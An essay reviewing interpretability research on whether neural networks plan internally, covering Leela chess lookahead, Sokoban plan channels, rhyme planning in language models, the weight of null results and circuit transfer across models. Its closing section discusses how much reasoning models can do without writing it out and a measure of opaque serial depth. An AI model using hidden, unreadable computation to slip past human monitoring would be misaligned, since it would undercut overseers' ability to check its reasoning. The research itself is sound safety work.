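Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network chooses a move in one forward pass and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. Each of the 64 squares is a token, and every square can attend to every other. Its developers trained it to match the results of searches by an earlier version.

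Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles. They dropped those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong, which left 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third if each player's turn counts as a move.

For activation patching, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied activations from the changed board into the original run, one square at a time. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move ends (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from that square, the changed square and the square where the first move ends, patching the most influential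 square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting the attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. A probe predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same probe on an untrained copy of the network.

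In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found weaker signs of lookahead to the fifth and seventh moves in the chess network Leela. Leela also seems to evaluate alternatives, since disrupting the squares of one winning line often made it choose another.

This is good evidence of lookahead, but not of a plan that the network keeps between moves. Leela receives each new position as a separate input and can redo the whole computation, much as Brinkmann and colleagues' tree model does at every step.

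### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to reward. Nobody gave the network a model of the game's rules or showed it correct solutions.

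The network keeps a vector for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained probes to read from this vector whether the player would later step onto the square and from which side, and whether a box would later leave it and which way. To test whether the network uses this information, they designed levels with a short and a long route and added the probes' directions to the activations to try to make the network take the long one. They used 200 levels for the player's route and 200 for a box's route. The table shows the percentage of successes, with randomly initialised probes as the control.

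| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route | 95 | 90 | 99 |
| Player's route, random probes | 34 | 30 | 28 |
| Box's route | 56 | 73 | 81 |
| Box's route, random probes | 32 | 31 | 4 |

The researchers kept blocking the short route at every step, so these figures alone don't show that the network holds on to an altered plan. That evidence comes from a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which studied a separately trained network of the same design. It found that particular channels of the network's memory, each with one value per square, store the future paths of the boxes and the player. Erasing what 59 of these path channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent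 for 37 randomly chosen path channels.

The network's weights extend the paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and shorten them when they meet an obstacle. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kind of channels in four more networks that started from different random weights.

Probes, patching and steering can therefore find planning in a neural network, but these results don't show how often they would find it in a language model. The researchers could guess that the network would store information about a square at that square, and each chess puzzle has one best line to look for. Jenner and colleagues also kept only the 2.5 per cent of their puzzles most likely to need lookahead. Nobody knows in advance where a language model would store a planned rhyme, or which couplets need one.

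### How a search can miss a circuit

Even in chess, a slightly different search would have failed, because patching the squares where future moves start has a negligible effect, while patching the squares where they end has a large one. Cruz's probes could decode the opponent's replies, but patching their squares showed no significant direct role when no other move ended on the same square as the reply. Leela may use this information indirectly, in a way that patching one square doesn't capture.

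A computation can also involve too many components for any one to stand out. In two groups of puzzles where the opponent replies on a different square from the first move, Cruz found no single attention head with a strong effect. Ma and Rui found the same pattern in Gemma-3-27B, where patching single heads had no effect, but patching five together redirected many rhymes.

A model sometimes gives the wrong output even though its circuit works. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which one of Leela's intermediate layers favoured the winning move but the final output did not. The signs of lookahead were much the same as in the puzzles Leela solved, but the late layers tended to replace sacrifices and checks with safer moves. Steering against this tendency recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost solutions. Jenner and colleagues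 had excluded the puzzles Leela got wrong because they saw no reason to expect Leela to represent the best line in them.

Something similar may happen with rhymes. Using the logit lens, Jacopin saw rhyming words in the intermediate layers of Llama 3.2 1B that had disappeared by the last layer. A model's failure to rhyme is therefore weak evidence that it never represented a rhyming word.

Feature-based methods can find only what their dictionary contains. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) cites an experiment in which a smaller sparse autoencoder lacked about a third of the features in a larger one trained on the same data. The small dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B could have missed rhyme words in the same way.

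Choosing a different method does not always help. Before turning to transcoders, Jacopin tried to redirect Gemma-2-2B's rhymes with six other methods, including probes, steering vectors and activation patching, and all six failed. As a control, Jacopin used steering vectors on a factual question. Adding the difference between the activations for France and Germany changed the answer from "Paris" to "Berlin" with a probability of 39 per cent. With the same procedure, the probability stayed below 0.5 per cent for every rhyme group.

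Jacopin first concluded that planning was invisible without transcoder features. Maar and colleagues, however, redirected rhymes in all 23 models they tested using steering vectors, and Jacopin has since limited the claim to the six methods as tested. The results may differ because Maar and colleagues averaged over many first lines and chose the best layer and position for each model. The control with France and Germany showed that the steering procedure worked for facts, but did not show that it was sensitive enough for rhymes.

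A failed search is also weaker evidence when it covers few prompts. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in about half of Haiku's poems. If each poem has an even chance of showing such features, a search of one poem will miss them half the time, and a search of five will miss them about 3 per cent of the time. Small samples also limit experiments that disable part of a model. When Jacopin skipped Gemma's last four layers, none of ten couplets rhymed, but that result is compatible with a true rhyming rate of up to 26 per cent.

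### What a circuit claim takes for granted

Lin and Liu argue that researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims about a network. For example, patching reveals a model's normal route only if the patch does not activate a route that is usually dormant. Lin and Liu examined ten papers from several branches of interpretability, and none had a section on such assumptions. Eight relied at least partly on a score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, without explaining why the score supports the causal claim.

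The ten papers were chosen to illustrate a point, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is. The second audit, of 30 papers, adds little evidence because the assessors saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where a section on assumptions would be unlikely to appear.

The criticism is mainly about positive claims, but a null result also depends on assumptions. To infer that a model has no plan, researchers must assume that their method can detect the form a plan would take and that no second copy of the plan makes up for the one they changed. They must also agree on what they are looking for. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that "circuit" and "mechanism" can refer to different quantities in different papers. The same is true of "planning", which is why Maar and colleagues and Ma and Rui drew such different conclusions from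 similar results.

A circuit may also have little to do with the task it is named after. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, from five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They ranked attention heads and whole feed-forward layers by importance and disabled the ones that recurred across examples. With one ranking method, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling other tasks' circuits. With the other, the difference was 5.4 points.

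The two ranking methods also disagreed. On an overlap scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical circuits), their circuits for the same task scored 0.23, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks scored 0.56. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but they varied so much between examples that the neurons common to most examples typically made up only about 4 per cent of any one circuit.

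None of the six tasks involves planning, but the same problem would affect a search for planning components. The components a model needs for planning may be ones it needs for almost everything, so a researcher who looks for components that matter only for planning could find none in a model that plans.

Differences between circuits can also be misleading. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used words of different frequencies to extract sequence-copying circuits from five sizes of Pythia. The circuits differed, but in models above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most of them recovered at least 99 per cent of a full circuit's accuracy. Other differences do matter. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit for one variant of a task reproduced only 39 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's performance on another variant, while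 that variant's own circuit reproduced 93 per cent.

### From a null result to a probability

A simple calculation shows how much the quality of the method matters. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model plans, and d the chance that the method detects planning in a model that does. If the method never gives a false alarm, the probability after a null result is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

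| Chance of detection | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38% | 71% |
| 90% | 9% | 29% |

If the odds of planning start out even, a null result from the weaker method lowers its probability only to 38 per cent, while one from the stronger method makes planning improbable. A second null result, from an independent method that detects planning 40 per cent of the time when it is present, would lower the 38 per cent to about 26. If both methods used the same incomplete feature dictionary, the second result would lower it much less.

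The rhyme studies don't provide a value for d, which depends on the kind of plan. Nainani and colleagues searched only one couplet, with small feature dictionaries, so 40 per cent is probably too high for their search.

Jacopin's later experiment on Gemma-2-2B, which replaced the activations at the line break in every layer, did not require a dictionary. It would probably have detected a plan for the rhyme that existed only at the line break, so its null result is stronger evidence against such a plan.

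For a larger model, the calculation needs another step, because the search was not on that model. Suppose that a large model plans with a probability of 95 per cent if its smaller relative does, and 60 per cent if the smaller one doesn't. These invented figures reflect the view that planning tends to persist as models grow and can also first appear in larger ones. If the small model has even odds of planning, the large one plans with a probability of about 78 per cent. Suppose a search that would detect planning 90 per cent of the time if it were present then finds none in the small model. The small model's probability falls to 9 per cent, but the large one's falls only to 63 per cent. The large model's probability would fall further if planning rarely appeared for the first time at a larger size.

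### Do circuits carry over to larger models?

Some circuits do persist with scale. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during their training on 300 billion tokens. One task is to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

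They examined the algorithm for this task most closely. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this to direct attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name or suppresses the repeated one. Models from 160 million parameters upwards use broadly the same steps, though the smallest lacks one type of head. The algorithm also persists when individual heads change what they do. In the 160-million-parameter model, one of the heads that copied the name suddenly stopped doing so after about 30 billion training tokens, and other heads took over.

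Tigges and colleagues studied tasks easy enough for small models, and they warn that harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways, may not follow the same pattern. They also studied only one model family and no models trained further after pretraining.

In their own results, the 70-million-parameter model never learns the task with the two names, but the next size up has the circuit for it. A search in the smaller model would have found nothing, and that result would have been misleading about larger models. Evidence that a circuit persists once it exists therefore doesn't show that a circuit missing from a small model will also be missing from larger ones.

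Later work has tried to predict a larger model's circuits from a smaller one's. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, trained a mapping from the importance of each component in a small model to that of each component in a larger one. They tested the mapping on tasks left out of its training and scored each predicted circuit by how much of the larger model's behaviour it preserved.

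Circuits predicted for Llama-3 3B from the 1B model scored between 0.31 and 0.51 on the six tasks. A random mapping scored 0.25, and circuits extracted directly from the larger model scored 0.25 to 0.52. Predictions were worse across larger gaps in size, and much worse for Qwen-2.5. Some of the success may not come from the two models having similar circuits, because the mapping still scored 0.40 on one task after the researchers scrambled the small model's values.

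Whether a search finds a circuit may depend more on the model's design than on its size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared three types of circuit in six models. In models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share some of their weights, the circuits were concentrated in one or two heads. In models with standard attention, they were spread more widely and were harder to disrupt. A search that tests one head at a time could therefore succeed in one model and fail in another of the same size, even if both do the same thing.

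*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found different circuits in three models of about 1 billion parameters. It argues that if such differences persist in models of 70 billion parameters or more, a circuit from one company's model will not carry over to another's. There is still no settled theory of which findings should generalise. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) proposes ways mechanisms in two models might correspond, for instance by developing at a similar stage of training.

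### Reasons to expect more planning in larger models

Planning seems to become more common with model size, as Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3. If this trend is real, a null result is expected in a 2-billion-parameter model and is little evidence against planning in a model many times larger. The failed searches provide some information about the size at which planning begins, although the partly formed circuits in the mid-sized Qwen-3 models suggest that there is no sharp threshold.

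Larger models usually have more layers, which allows more dependent steps in one forward pass. In 1987, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that a standard form of planning under uncertainty is among the hardest problems that computers can solve in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists believe that circuits with few layers cannot solve such problems. Extra layers make longer computations possible, but they don't guarantee that a model will learn them. Saparov and colleagues' larger graph-search models did not learn to search more reliably, though the largest had only 60 million parameters.

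After pretraining, developers now also train most large models with reinforcement learning, in which the model has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier output. The Sokoban networks learned to store and revise plans from reinforcement learning alone, but they had a different architecture and a task that punishes short-sighted moves, so they don't show that the same happens in language models. According to Shao and colleagues, earlier work found that fine-tuning often strengthens mechanisms a model already has instead of creating new ones. If that also holds for reinforcement learning, a weak planning circuit from pretraining could become an important one. Either way, a failed search in a base model doesn't show what later training will do.

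### How far current models reason without writing

Researchers can also measure directly how much a large model can do before it writes anything. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave models tasks from 43 benchmarks and made them answer without a chain of thought. It measured how long a person typically needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time. Models have improved both with and without written reasoning, but most of the progress since GPT-4 has come from reasoning that models write out.

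Redwood Research treats its estimates as a lower bound because a forced short answer may be an unfamiliar format for the model. Some benchmark questions also test memory more than reasoning. The results indicate how much reasoning a model could do without writing it out, not how much it normally does that way. Some models write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

Informal tests suggest that models' ability to reason without writing out the steps is uneven and improving quickly. GPT-5.5 could not reliably count down while replacing every multiple of 7 with another string, though each number needs very little calculation. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra, however, answers many questions that require chaining several facts, including newly invented ones, and does much better than earlier models. One suggested explanation is that it loops, running the same layers more than once in a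 forward pass, but OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater general ability. Looping also helped Zhang and colleagues' small transformer combine facts.

Such designs make the number of layers a poor guide to how much hidden computation a model can do. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* therefore proposes a measure, based on an earlier idea from Google DeepMind, of the longest chain of dependent computations that does not pass through something people can read, such as a written token. This chain is longer than the number of distinct layers suggests in looped models and in models that pass hidden vectors instead of text from one step to the next. The measure puts an upper limit on how many steps a model could take in sequence without writing, but researchers would still need the probes and interventions they have used on small models to test whether any of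 those steps amount to a plan.
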